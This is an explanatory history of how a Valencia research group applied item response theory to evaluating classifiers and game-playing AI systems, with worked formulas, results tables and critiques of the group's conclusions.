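# The VRAIN group's use of item response theory to evaluate AI systems

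## Up to 2015: item response theory and the reasons for applying it to AI

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. The models use only a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. In 2015 a group of computer scientists, most of them in or near Valencia, began to apply IRT to artificial intelligence. They treated AI systems as the test-takers and problems from benchmarks (fixed collections that researchers use to compare systems) as the questions. In IRT, a question is called an *item* and whoever answers it is called a *respondent*. In the group's first studies, the items were instances, the labelled examples that make up a dataset, such as one patient's record with the diagnosis attached. The respondents were classifiers, programs that assign each instance to a class.

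José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, has been involved in this work throughout. Hernández-Orallo is now Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, on partial leave from a chair at VRAIN, the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, also of the Universitat Politècnica de València, was first author of most of the group's IRT papers between 2016 and 2019. Ricardo Prudêncio works at the Universidade Federal de Pernambuco in Recife, Brazil. Adolfo Martínez-Usó, a co-author of the early papers, was at the Universitat Jaume I in Castelló by 2016.

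### What an average score hides

Two classifiers that each get 80% of a dataset right may fail on exactly the same instances or have no failures in common. One might miss only the hardest fifth of the instances while the other misses scattered easy ones, and their scores would not show the difference. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* makes the same criticism of today's benchmarks and presents IRT as psychology's answer to the same problem.

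An obvious fix is to count how many classifiers get each instance wrong. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014), in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, ran nine learning algorithms over more than 190,000 instances from 64 datasets. They defined an instance's hardness as one minus the average probability that the algorithms gave to its correct label. At least half of the algorithms misclassified 17.5% of the instances, and all nine misclassified 2.3%. The main cause was class overlap, where instances of different classes have similar features. Smith and colleagues chose the nine algorithms for their diversity, but acknowledged that a different set would give somewhat different hardness values.

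Average hardness doesn't show which classifiers succeed on an instance, though. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with two instances that only 10% of classifiers get right. The best 10% of classifiers for that dataset get the first one right, while an arbitrary 10%, good and bad alike, get the second one right. Both instances have the same average error, but the first is hard in the ordinary sense, and the result on it helps in choosing between strong classifiers. The result on the second is almost useless for that choice, since the instance may be an oddity or have the wrong label.

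### The three-parameter model

IRT keeps track of who succeeded. Its models relate the chance of a correct answer to the ability of the respondent, and the curve that results for each item is the item characteristic curve. The version that the Valencia group took as its starting point is the three-parameter logistic model, or 3PL:

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here P(θ) is the probability that a respondent of ability θ answers the item correctly, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The other three symbols belong to the item:

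- *b* is the difficulty. It sits on the same scale as ability and marks the point where the curve is steepest. When *c* is zero, a respondent whose ability equals *b* has an even chance.
- *a* is the discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success changes with ability. The slope at the point θ = *b* is *a*(1 − *c*)/4. It can be negative, for an item that weaker respondents solve more often than stronger ones, a case that became important once the group tested varied classifiers.
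- *c* is the guessing parameter, the chance of success that remains for a respondent of extremely low ability (provided *a* is positive).

If an item has *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1, the exponent is zero for a respondent of ability 3, so the fraction is 0.9/2 and the probability of success is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. At ability 2 the exponent is 2 and the probability is 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e²), or about 0.21. At ability 4 it is about 0.89. The curve flattens below ability 2 and above ability 4, so the item is of little use for telling respondents apart there. For example, respondents of ability −1 and 0 both succeed about one time in ten.

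The simpler models come from fixing some of the parameters. The two-parameter model (2PL) sets *c* to zero, and the one-parameter model (1PL) also fixes *a* at a common value, usually 1. For an item of difficulty 3 they give these probabilities:

| Ability | 3PL (*a* = 2, *c* = 0.1) | 2PL (*a* = 2) | 1PL (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

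The choice between them matters for the 10% problem. In the 1PL model, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many respondents solved it, so the two instances would get the same difficulty, just as they have the same average error. Separating them requires the discrimination parameter. The instance that only the best classifiers solve gets a steep curve far to the right, and the one that an arbitrary tenth of classifiers solve gets a nearly flat curve.

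Evidence from human testing supported including this extra parameter. The statistician Allan Birnbaum set out the logistic models in *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968), where the 1PL appears as a special case that Georg Rasch had developed. Birnbaum examined how strongly success on each item correlated with the total score in five language tests, using a sample of 3,805 examinees. The correlation varied from item to item by at least five times what sampling error would produce.

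Birnbaum motivated the guessing parameter, *c*, by supposing that an examinee who does not know the answer picks one of five options at random and is right a fifth of the time. He added that the formula could fit the data whether or not examinees behaved this way. When the group tried to interpret *c* as a classifier's success rate from blind guessing, it found that the same caution applied.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

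Maximum likelihood can estimate the difficulties from known abilities, or the abilities from known difficulties, by choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. In practice both are unknown, so Birnbaum's method alternates between them, estimating each from the current estimates of the other. It assumes local independence, which means that for a given ability, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another.

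In a toy example of the method, five systems attempt three instances, and a table records 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

| System | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The calculation has to exclude System E because it solved every instance. The higher the ability we assume for it, the more probable its perfect record becomes, so its ability has no finite estimate. The same would be true of a system with no right answers, or of the difficulty of an instance that every system or no system solved. The calculation for the remaining four systems under the 1PL model is as follows.

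1. Start with rough abilities. The logarithm of right answers over wrong ones will do: 0.69 for A and B, −0.69 for C and D.
2. Treat those abilities as true and find the most likely difficulty of each instance. In the 1PL model this is the value at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. Instance 1, which three of the four systems solved, gets −1.22. Instance 2 gets 0 and instance 3 gets 1.22.
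3. Treat those difficulties as true and re-estimate the abilities in the same way. They move out to 0.86 and −0.86.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new abilities, and stop when the numbers no longer change. The second round gives difficulties of ±1.28 and abilities of ±0.87, and the process settles at ±1.29 and ±0.87.

With the final values, system A has success probabilities of 0.90, 0.71 and 0.40 on the three instances. Apart from rounding, these add up to 2, the number of instances it answered correctly.

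A and B have the same estimated ability although they solved different instances, because the 1PL estimate depends only on the number of right answers. Under the 2PL model, it also depends on which instances were solved. Birnbaum showed that, once the item parameters are known, all the information about ability is contained in a score that weights each right answer by the discrimination of its item. A system that solves the highly discriminating instances can therefore rank above one with more right answers. Estimating those weights takes far more than four respondents, which is a practical difficulty in AI because datasets have plenty of instances, but a large population of different classifiers is harder to obtain.

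### Why the scale depends on who takes the test

Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty in the solution changes the abilities to 10.87 and 9.13, and the difficulties to 8.71, 10 and 11.29. Every probability stays the same, because the formula contains only the difference θ − *b*. The answers therefore don't determine where zero lies on the scale. In the 2PL and 3PL models they don't determine the unit either, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

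Researchers fix the scale by convention. One common rule, which the toy example follows, puts zero at the average difficulty of the items. Another puts it at the average ability of the respondents. Either way, the zero depends on the particular set of items and respondents in the table. In an example from Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001), the same 16 examinees take two ten-item tests of the same trait. One examinee answers four items correctly on the first test and seven on the second, which is easier. The examinee's estimated ability rises from −0.42 to 1.02, though their actual ability has not changed, because zero is set at the average difficulty of each test.

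In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) called their indicators "populational" and warned that the values may change if the set of systems or problems changes.

Part of this dependence is harmless. If the model fits, a new set of respondents only shifts or stretches the scale, and a few shared items are enough to align the old scale with the new one. The dependence is more serious when new respondents find different items hard. For example, if a new type of classifier correctly classifies instances that all the others got wrong, the order of difficulty changes, and shifting or stretching the scale cannot correct that. This is a much greater concern for AI systems than for human examinees, who belong to one species and have had roughly similar schooling, because AI systems have no such common background. Ability scales that need no population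 came only in the group's work after 2022.

### From tasks to abilities

The case for using psychometrics in AI evaluation predates the first IRT experiments. Hernández-Orallo began his 2014 summer-school lecture, *AI Evaluation*, with two definitions of the field. John McCarthy defined AI as making intelligent machines, while Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Researchers had mostly followed Minsky, so their evaluations checked whether a system performed a given task. The lecture grew into the journal article *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016).

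Hernández-Orallo thought task-oriented evaluation appropriate for specialised systems. A medical or military device, for example, should pass a test of the job it will do. But task scores are weak evidence of intelligence, because designers can build the solution in. The extreme case is the "big switch", a program that recognises which problem it faces and runs a ready-made solution. In that sense, a benchmark often evaluates the researchers. On this view, the team behind Deep Blue, rather than the program, beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Users will also ask assistants and household robots to do tasks that no designer foresaw, so success on a fixed list of tasks is weak evidence of how well these systems will perform. Hernández-Orallo proposed ability-oriented evaluation for such systems. The lecture defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well across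 a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task but not sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving.

*Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, still uses this distinction to argue that isolated successes reveal too little about how a system will cope with change.

Hernández-Orallo's lecture covered IRT under task-oriented evaluation, as a way to choose test problems efficiently. Easy problems provide little information about strong systems, as do hard problems about weak ones, so an adaptive test picks each item based on earlier answers. Hernández-Orallo noted that no AI benchmark did this at the time. For measuring abilities, he turned to human and animal cognitive tests, and to tests whose difficulty follows from the computational complexity of the problem. IRT does have a parameter called ability, θ, but its estimate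 from a single dataset is a position relative to that dataset's instances. The model does not guarantee that θ measures an ability that carries over to other tasks.

### The 2015 pilot

Prudêncio, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Usó presented the first trial at LMCE (2015), a workshop on learning over multiple contexts held in Porto that September. DMIP's *Publications*, the Valencia team's own list, includes it as *Analysis of instance hardness in machine learning using item response theory*. The items were instances from classification datasets. The respondents were all random forests, classifiers that take a vote among many decision trees, and differed only in their number of trees.

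Forests with more trees had higher estimated ability. A year later, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues described the results as "very smooth" and much as one would expect. Much of that smoothness came from the choice of respondents. Forests that differ in one setting line up naturally from weak to strong, as a model with a single ability assumes, and they have little opportunity to succeed on different instances for different reasons. Detecting the awkward kind of instance in the 10% contrast, which an arbitrary few classifiers solve, requires a more varied set of classifiers.

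The pilot also covered few datasets, and it did not establish how the model would handle a classifier that guesses at random or one that is always right. The researchers had hoped to relate the guessing parameter to the class proportions in the data, but they could not interpret the values they got.

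## 2016 to 2019: what the difficulty of single instances showed about classifiers

The 2015 pilot had tested only random forests. For the 2016 paper, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ran techniques with several settings to produce 128 classifiers from 15 families, including decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines (SVMs) and nearest-neighbour methods. They split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine and recorded the answers on the tenth, then rotated the parts, so that no classifier answered for an instance it had trained on.

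They also added seven artificial classifiers as reference points. The optimal classifier is always right and the pessimal one always wrong, which is possible because both have access to the true labels. The majority classifier always answers with the most common class and the minority classifier with the rarest. The three random classifiers draw their answers in proportion to the class frequencies.

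The researchers fitted a 3PL curve to every instance of nine datasets, and the paper presents two of these datasets. Cassini is an artificial dataset of 200 instances with two features and three classes, and the researchers added 10% noise to it. Heart-Statlog, one of eight real datasets from the public UCI repository, has 270 patient records with 13 attributes and two classes.

### Negative discrimination and wrong labels

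In Cassini, 180 instances had positive discrimination and 20 had negative discrimination. The 20 were exactly the noisy ones. Success on a mislabelled instance falls as ability rises because a strong classifier has learned which class occupies each region of the data and predicts that class, which is scored as wrong. A weak classifier has learned the regions badly and sometimes predicts the recorded label by accident, which is scored as correct.

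The difficulty parameter changes its meaning for such items. One of the noisy instances, which the paper labels "e", has *a* = −1.571, *b* = −0.998 and *c* = 0. Another, "f", has *a* = −1.708, *b* = −2.113 and *c* = 0. The 3PL formula gives these chances of success, with an ordinary item for comparison:

| Ability | Item "e" | Item "f" | Ordinary item (*a* = 1.571, *b* = −0.998) |
|---|---|---|---|
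| −3 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.96 |

A *b* of about −1 normally marks an easy item, and classifiers of ability 1 solve the ordinary item 96% of the time, but they solve "e" only 4% of the time. For "e", *b* is still the ability at which a classifier has a 50% chance of success, but above that ability the chance falls below 50%. The order of difficulty also reverses. Item "f" has a lower *b* than "e", which would normally make it easier, but classifiers do worse on it at every ability in the table.

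Heart-Statlog had no deliberately added noise, and its instances with negative discrimination mostly lay in regions where the other class dominates. Such a record may have the wrong diagnosis, or it may belong to a patient who is ill despite looking healthy on all 13 attributes. The response pattern alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

The approach does find real labelling errors in much larger collections. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks with about 21,000 items. For each item, they compared the fit of two curves, one on which the strongest models agree with the answer key and one on which they disagree. Of the 200 items that fitted the second curve best relative to the first, 95% had wrong labels, according to a strong language model that weighed several models' judgments. Simply ranking items by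 lowest discrimination in a 2PL model, which is closer to the 2016 approach, also reached 95% over the first 100 items but fell to 72.5% over 200.

### The guessing parameter

The pilot had not explained the guessing parameter, *c*. If *c* measured blind guessing, it should be about a third for a dataset with three classes. The four example instances with positive discrimination in the Cassini data had values of 0.18, 0.71, 0.0002 and 0.05. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report that in the real datasets, too, *c* followed neither the number of classes nor their proportions.

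The Cassini classes make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the data, so a classifier that guesses in those proportions should be right 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36% of the time. The researchers used each random classifier's estimated ability to read its probability of success off all 200 curves, and the averages were 0.35, 0.36 and 0.36. The probabilities for single instances ranged from 0.06 to 0.71. The averages' agreement with chance is not very surprising, since the model fits each ability as closely as possible to that classifier's record, but it does show where random guessing falls on the ability scale.

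The pessimal classifier gets every answer wrong, even when there are only two classes, so the bottom of the scale lies below chance. This contradicts the usual reading of *c*, which assumes that the weakest possible respondent guesses. The group concluded that *c* is only an extra degree of freedom that helps the curve fit. They suggested using the random classifiers as a fixed point instead, by setting zero ability at their level.

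### Why the perfect classifier did not come first

Estimated ability correlated strongly with accuracy on both datasets, but many classifiers ranked above the optimal one because of the instances with negative discrimination. On item "e", the model predicts that a very able classifier will fail, so a success there counts as evidence of low ability.

This effect can give a classifier with one wrong answer a higher estimated ability than a classifier with none. Suppose a test consists of nine copies of the ordinary item in the table above and one copy of "e". Let *P* be a classifier's chance of solving an ordinary item. Its chance of solving "e" is then 1 − *P*, and its chance of solving all ten items is *P*⁹(1 − *P*). This is largest at *P* = 0.9, which corresponds to an ability of 0.40. The chance of solving the nine ordinary items and failing "e" is *P*¹⁰, which keeps growing with ability,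 so the ability estimate for a classifier with that record has no upper limit.

When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues removed the negative-discrimination instances and estimated everything again, the optimal classifier came first and the pessimal one last. They still accepted the original ranking, and decided that they had been wrong to expect maximum ability from a classifier that makes no mistakes. In their view, good classifiers make mistakes on noisy instances, so a perfect record means that the dataset is very simple, that the classifier has overfitted (learned the accidents of its data as if they were patterns), or that it is cheating, as the optimal classifier was by reading the labels.

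This defence holds for Cassini, because agreeing with a wrong label is no sign of skill. Land and Bikel's study of reward models, which are language models that score other models' answers, also supports it. One reward model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. This suggests that it had been trained on benchmark data or tuned too closely to the benchmark, though the responses alone are not enough to tell which.

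But the model cannot detect cheating. It lowers the estimated ability of any respondent that succeeds where the strong members of the pool fail. If a new kind of classifier correctly diagnosed the unusual heart patients that every good classifier gets wrong, its estimated ability would fall too. The defence therefore works only where the labels are wrong, and someone has to check whether they are. Readers who treat ability as a refined version of accuracy can easily miss this, and *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations assume about capability, warns of such misreadings.

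### Cleaning the test or discarding hard cases

Many educational testing manuals recommend discarding items whose scores correlate negatively with the total, according to *Unfair items detection in educational measurement* (2012). Martínez-Plumed and colleagues saw an advantage in discarding such instances when comparing classifiers, since ability then tracks quality better. They were more doubtful about removing them from training data, and admitted that they could not tell noise from odd instances with correct labels. The improved ranking isn't independent evidence that the removed labels were wrong, because removing instances that strong classifiers fail makes the remaining labels agree more with those classifiers, whatever the reason for the failures.

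Later work with Prudêncio shows how much can depend on the choice. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2021) applied the 3PL model to 60 datasets from a standard benchmark, OpenML-CC18, and found that on one, "jm1", the worst classifiers got the highest scores. Their follow-up, *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025), described a similar inversion on "ilpd", a dataset of 416 liver patients and 167 other people. The optimal classifier scored worst until they excluded the negative-discrimination instances.

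They suggested class imbalance as one possible cause. If strong classifiers favour the larger class, they will misclassify members of the smaller one that weaker classifiers happen to get right. Removing those instances would then discard valid cases of people without liver disease. The results across all 60 datasets give little support to this explanation. If imbalance were the cause, average discrimination should be higher where the smallest class made up a larger share, but it was slightly lower (a correlation of −0.24), although the comparison mixes two-class datasets with others that have many classes. The choice of classifiers may also matter, because 120 of the 139 were neural networks that differed only in depth, and a quirk of that family could make discrimination negative for many instances.

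Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, list four possible causes of a bad item: a wrong answer key, faulty grading, ambiguity, and a question that draws on a skill other than the one the test is meant to measure. Their statistic flags suspicious items but doesn't identify the cause, so they suggest using it to decide which items human reviewers should read first. Negative discrimination is best used in the same way. Automatically deleting every flagged instance would have been right for Cassini, where the researchers knew where the noise was, but it is risky for Heart or "ilpd".

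### System characteristic curves

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also inverted the item characteristic curve by plotting one classifier's success rate against instance difficulty. They called the result a classifier characteristic curve, though the general term is system characteristic curve. For the Heart dataset, they left out instances with negative discrimination, sorted the rest by difficulty (*b*) and divided them into six equal groups. They then calculated how often each of nine classifiers was right in each group.

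On the two easiest groups, every classifier except the random one did well. In the fifth group, two of the simpler methods dropped to 0.81, while the neural network and the SVM were still right every time. In the hardest group, the random forest scored 0.83, the neural network 0.81 and the SVM 0.78.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an instance using the two most similar training examples, was the best of all on easy and medium instances but the second worst on the hardest. This drop can't be seen from its overall accuracy, which was 0.93, not far below the 0.96 of the SVM and the random forest. The researchers thought that IRT difficulty might be related to how often an instance's closest neighbours share its class. If so, a method that relies on the neighbours will do very well until instances are difficult enough that their neighbours often belong to a different class.

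The gaps between the leaders on the hardest instances are too small to rank them. With 270 records, each of the six groups held at most 45, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.81 amounts to about one patient. The fall of the nearest-neighbour method is more interesting, though it comes from a single dataset.

A second version of the plot put discrimination on the horizontal axis. The classifiers that did best on instances with positive discrimination generally did worst on those with negative discrimination, as expected from the definition of negative discrimination. The SVM misclassified the negative instances so consistently that its errors could almost be used to detect them. Instances with very high discrimination separated the classifiers most clearly, so a few of them could distinguish classifiers as well as many ordinary instances.

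### Proposed uses and the 2019 article

The 2016 paper proposed three areas of use:

- **Training.** A pool of cheap classifiers could identify noisy instances before a more expensive method trains on the data. Some methods might also learn better if they met easy, discriminating examples first.
- **Choosing a classifier for each case.** If users could anticipate how hard a new instance is, the system characteristic curves would tell them which classifier to trust with it. On Heart, that would mean nearest neighbours for the easier patients and a random forest for the hardest.
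- **Evaluation.** By analogy with human testing, an adaptive test could estimate a classifier's ability from about a dozen instances. This would help most where an expert has to be paid to label each instance.

The second proposal needs a way to predict an instance's difficulty before anyone knows the answer, and the group developed one only later. Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues also used instance difficulty to test robustness. In *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, they treated a failure as more unexpected the easier the instance was.

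The researchers acknowledged that fitting IRT models to millions of instances would take a lot of computation, although one can work with a sample. They also called IRT "an overkill" for anyone who wants only difficulty, which simpler methods can estimate. The discrimination parameter and the interpretation of ability justify the computation.

Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues (2019) extended the study into a journal article, *Item response theory in AI*. They compared the IRT parameters with existing measures of instance hardness and developed the characteristic curves as another way to compare classifiers. According to Cardoso and colleagues, the experiments covered 12 real datasets and one artificial one, with 128 classifiers from 11 families. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also compared the logistic models and found the 3PL the most consistent, so they kept the guessing parameter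 even though it no longer represented guessing. They expanded the list of uses to five, adding building portfolios of algorithms and understanding what makes a dataset complex.

Its most practical advice was to fit fewer than 1,000 instances at a time, because the standard software may otherwise fail to converge or may stop at a local optimum. Cardoso and colleagues capped their test sets at 500 instances and still could not fit one dataset.

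Estimation remains a weak point now that the respondents are language models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could give unreliable results when there were few models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which has only 24 respondents, forces every discrimination to be positive to keep the estimates stable. This is reasonable, but it rules out the negative values that exposed the noise in Cassini.

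### From right or wrong to predicted probabilities

Many classifiers give a probability for each class, but a table of right and wrong answers leaves these probabilities out. A classifier that gives the correct class 51% gets the same mark as one that gives it 99%. *β³-IRT* (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019) used the probability assigned to the correct class as the response. The paper was a collaboration between Prudêncio and researchers including Peter Flach in Bristol.

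In their model, ability θ and difficulty *b* both lie between 0 and 1, and there is no guessing parameter. The expected response *p* follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{\theta/(1-\theta)}{b/(1-b)}\right)^{a}$$

For a classifier of ability 0.8 and an instance of difficulty 0.5, the fraction in brackets is 4. The expected response is 0.8 with *a* = 1, 0.94 with *a* = 2, and 0.2 with *a* = −1. Actual responses follow a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with the expected response as its mean.

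Chen and colleagues stressed that their curves need not have the usual S shape. When *a* is between 0 and 1, the curve is steep at both ends and flat in the middle, so the item separates very weak respondents from weak ones and very strong from strong. The model differs from 2PL more in what counts as a response than in the formula for the expected response, which is the 2PL formula with the log odds of ability and difficulty in place of their raw values.

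They tested 12 classifiers, three of them artificial, on two synthetic datasets and on images of handwritten 3s and 5s, and flipped 20% of the test labels. Instances near the boundary between the classes had higher difficulty and lower discrimination than instances far from it. This makes sense when classifiers answer with probabilities, because near the boundary even a good classifier should answer close to 50%, much like a poor one.

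The instances with negative discrimination were mostly those with flipped labels, and without flipped labels the model inferred no negative values. When the researchers held discrimination fixed, the model gave mislabelled instances a high difficulty. When discrimination could go negative, the model treated many of them as easy instances with the wrong label, which better describes a clear 3 labelled as a 5. But the method needs training data with very few wrong labels, because noise in training distorts the abilities of all the classifiers. On the Cassini toy dataset, detection was perfect even though the classifiers had trained on noisy data, which suggests that this dataset was unusually easy.

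Chen and colleagues proposed ability as a new measure of how well a classifier estimates probabilities. It was robust in one respect, staying nearly constant until half of the test labels were wrong. Its ranking of the classifiers on the handwritten digits is harder to accept:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average response | Log loss (lower is better) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.783 | 0.783 | 2.46 | 0.838 |
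| Naive Bayes | 0.643 | 0.644 | 10.61 | 0.742 |
| AdaBoost | 0.775 | 0.562 | 0.60 | 0.489 |

AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, was nearly as accurate as the neural network and had the best log loss of the nine ordinary classifiers, yet it had the lowest ability. Its probabilities were cautious, and the item response model gives higher ability to classifiers that are confident in the correct class. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and with a fifth of the labels flipped, a confident classifier will make some. The ability ranking would therefore be a poor guide for a user who needs cautious probabilities, though the comparison doesn't establish that log loss was the better measure.

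Fitting the older model could also give an item's discrimination the wrong sign. A high response can mean that ability exceeds difficulty on an item with positive discrimination, or that difficulty exceeds ability on an item with negative discrimination, and the fitting procedure can confuse the two. In *β⁴-IRT*, Ferreira-Junior, Silva Filho and colleagues (2023), again with Prudêncio, simulated 1,000 items with known parameters and fitted the older model by maximum likelihood. The sign was wrong for 109 items, and each such error could make a correctly labelled item look mislabelled or hide a labelling error. They split discrimination into a sign and a size, and set the initial sign from the correlation between the responses to an item and the respondents' average scores. With those starting values, the new model got every sign right.

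## 2017 to 2025: video games and whole datasets as test items

An item can be much larger than a single labelled instance. In 2017 Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo presented a workshop paper in which each item was an Atari game and the respondents were programs that play it. They added a second set of games in their 2018 preprint, and the final version appeared in IEEE Transactions on Games. They wanted to know whether AI systems were improving at games in general or by specialising in certain kinds, which an average score can't show.

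### Turning game scores into successes and failures

The Atari games came from the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark built on a console of the late 1970s and 1980s. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo gathered results from about a dozen papers, covering about 40 techniques on the 49 games that most papers report. Most of the techniques used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error, and many were variants of the deep Q-network (DQN).

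The second set came from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, which tests programs on simple two-dimensional games that the programs' designers have not seen. The 23 entrants, called controllers, played 49 games with five levels each, and played each level five times, for a total of 28,175 trials. Unlike the Atari techniques, the controllers could try moves in a simulator before choosing one.

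Raw points aren't comparable between games, since 10,000 may be a poor score in one and 50 a good score in another. An Atari technique therefore counted as successful on a game if it at least matched the human score. A controller counted as successful if it won at least as often as it lost, which meant at least three wins in five attempts. These thresholds discard a lot of detail, since a technique that reaches 99% of the human score fails the game just like one that plays at random.

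The researchers fitted the 2PL model, which has no guessing parameter, because a program that acts at random should do badly at a video game. They had to drop every game on which all respondents had the same result, since such a game has no finite difficulty. This removed seven Atari games on which no technique reached human level, including Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge, and Krull, on which every technique did. The remaining 41 games therefore leave out the seven hardest, which is a weakness in a study of how techniques cope with difficulty.

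### What the item parameters mean for games

| | Atari | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Items analysed | 41 | 154 |
| Items with negative discrimination | 4 | 6 |
| Range of difficulty | −10.51 to 8.22 | −29.58 to 84.53 |
| Range of discrimination | −0.64 to 58.27 | −0.19 to 123.22 |

Tennis had the highest difficulty of the Atari games, 8.22, but its discrimination was −0.13, meaning that weaker techniques tended to do better at it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggested that this might be because a program has to learn fairly elaborate behaviour before it wins any points, but can avoid heavy losses by never serving.

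They described Tennis as a difficult game, but its fitted curve does not support that. Its discrimination is negative, so *b* does not have its usual meaning, as with the mislabelled instances in Cassini. The curve gives a technique of average ability, which is zero on this scale, about a 74% chance of reaching human level at Tennis, and a technique of ability 2 about 69%. "factorymanager.3" also has negative discrimination (−0.15). It has the third-highest *b* of the competition items, 20.9, yet its curve gives an average controller a 96% chance of success. That is about one failure among 23 controllers, so the discrimination may be negative only because one able controller lost.

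The extreme values in the table also need careful reading. If abilities follow a normal distribution around zero, nearly all of them lie between −3 and 3, so a difficulty of 84.53 is far above any controller's ability. Yet at least one controller must have succeeded on that item and at least one must have failed, or the researchers would have dropped it. A curve centred at 84.53 can fit those results only if its discrimination is within about 0.04 of zero. The item's curve is therefore nearly flat, which means that success on it hardly depends on ability.

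Conversely, with a discrimination of 123.22, the chance of success jumps from 8% to 92% within 0.04 units of ability. Estimates like this typically arise when every respondent above a certain ability succeeded and every one below it failed, because the fit then keeps improving as the curve gets steeper. The researchers did not have to reject any model for poor fit or inconsistent results, but with 23 respondents only a severe misfit would be visible.

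### Regularity and generality

Up to this point, items had two parameters, difficulty and discrimination, while respondents had only ability. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed a second respondent parameter, generality, as the counterpart to discrimination. They gave the example of a pocket calculator that fails on numbers too long for its display. We still consider it a general tool for multiplication because it fails on the harder problems, but we would not say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers, because its failures would not depend on difficulty.

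They first defined regularity, which ignores difficulty. It is the inverse of the variance of an agent's scores over all problems:

$$\text{regularity}_j = \frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Generality uses the variance within each level of difficulty *h*, adds up these variances and takes the inverse:

$$\gamma_j = \frac{1}{\sum_h \left(\sigma_j^{[h]}\right)^2}$$

Suppose a benchmark has four easy problems and four hard ones, and two agents each solve half of the eight.

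| Agent | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Regularity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 | infinite |
| B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both agents have an average of 0.5 and an overall variance of 0.25, so their regularity is 1/0.25 = 4. Agent A has zero variance within the easy problems and within the hard ones, so its generality, the inverse of the total, is infinite. Agent B has a variance of 0.25 at each level, which adds up to 0.5 and gives a generality of 2. B's successes must follow some pattern other than difficulty, such as being good at shooting games and bad at puzzles.

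Generality has to be read together with ability, because an agent that solves nothing also has infinite generality. If two agents are perfectly general, the more able one solves everything the other solves.

A perfectly general agent like A has a system characteristic curve that drops vertically from 1 to 0. For the games, the researchers therefore used the slope of each agent's observed curve, at the point where its mean score is 0.5, as a proxy for generality. They could not use the fitted 2PL curves because agents in that model differ only in ability, so their curves all have the same slope if items discriminate equally. For this analysis they also returned to continuous scores between 0 and 1 instead of successes and failures.

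The slope measure can disagree with the generality formula it stands in for. An agent that scores exactly 0.5 on every problem has no variance at any level, so its generality is infinite by the formula. But its curve is flat, so by the slope measure it is the least general agent possible.

### Whether progress had cost generality

| Correlation between | Atari | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and regularity | −0.68 | −0.84 |
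| Ability and generality (slope) | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Regularity and generality (slope) | 0.62 | 0.40 |

More able agents were less regular. This is partly arithmetic, because an agent that fails at everything is perfectly regular and becomes less regular once it masters a few games. But ability and generality were almost unrelated, which Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found reassuring. They concluded that progress on the two benchmarks was not significantly due to a loss of generality.

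The samples are too small to support that conclusion. If the 40 Atari techniques were independent, their correlation of −0.16 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.16. For the 23 controllers, the interval around −0.03 runs from about −0.44 to 0.39. Both intervals are consistent with a moderate loss of generality as ability rises. The true uncertainty for Atari is larger, because many of the techniques were variants of DQN and so not independent. The competition results also cannot show progress over time, because all the controllers entered in the same year.

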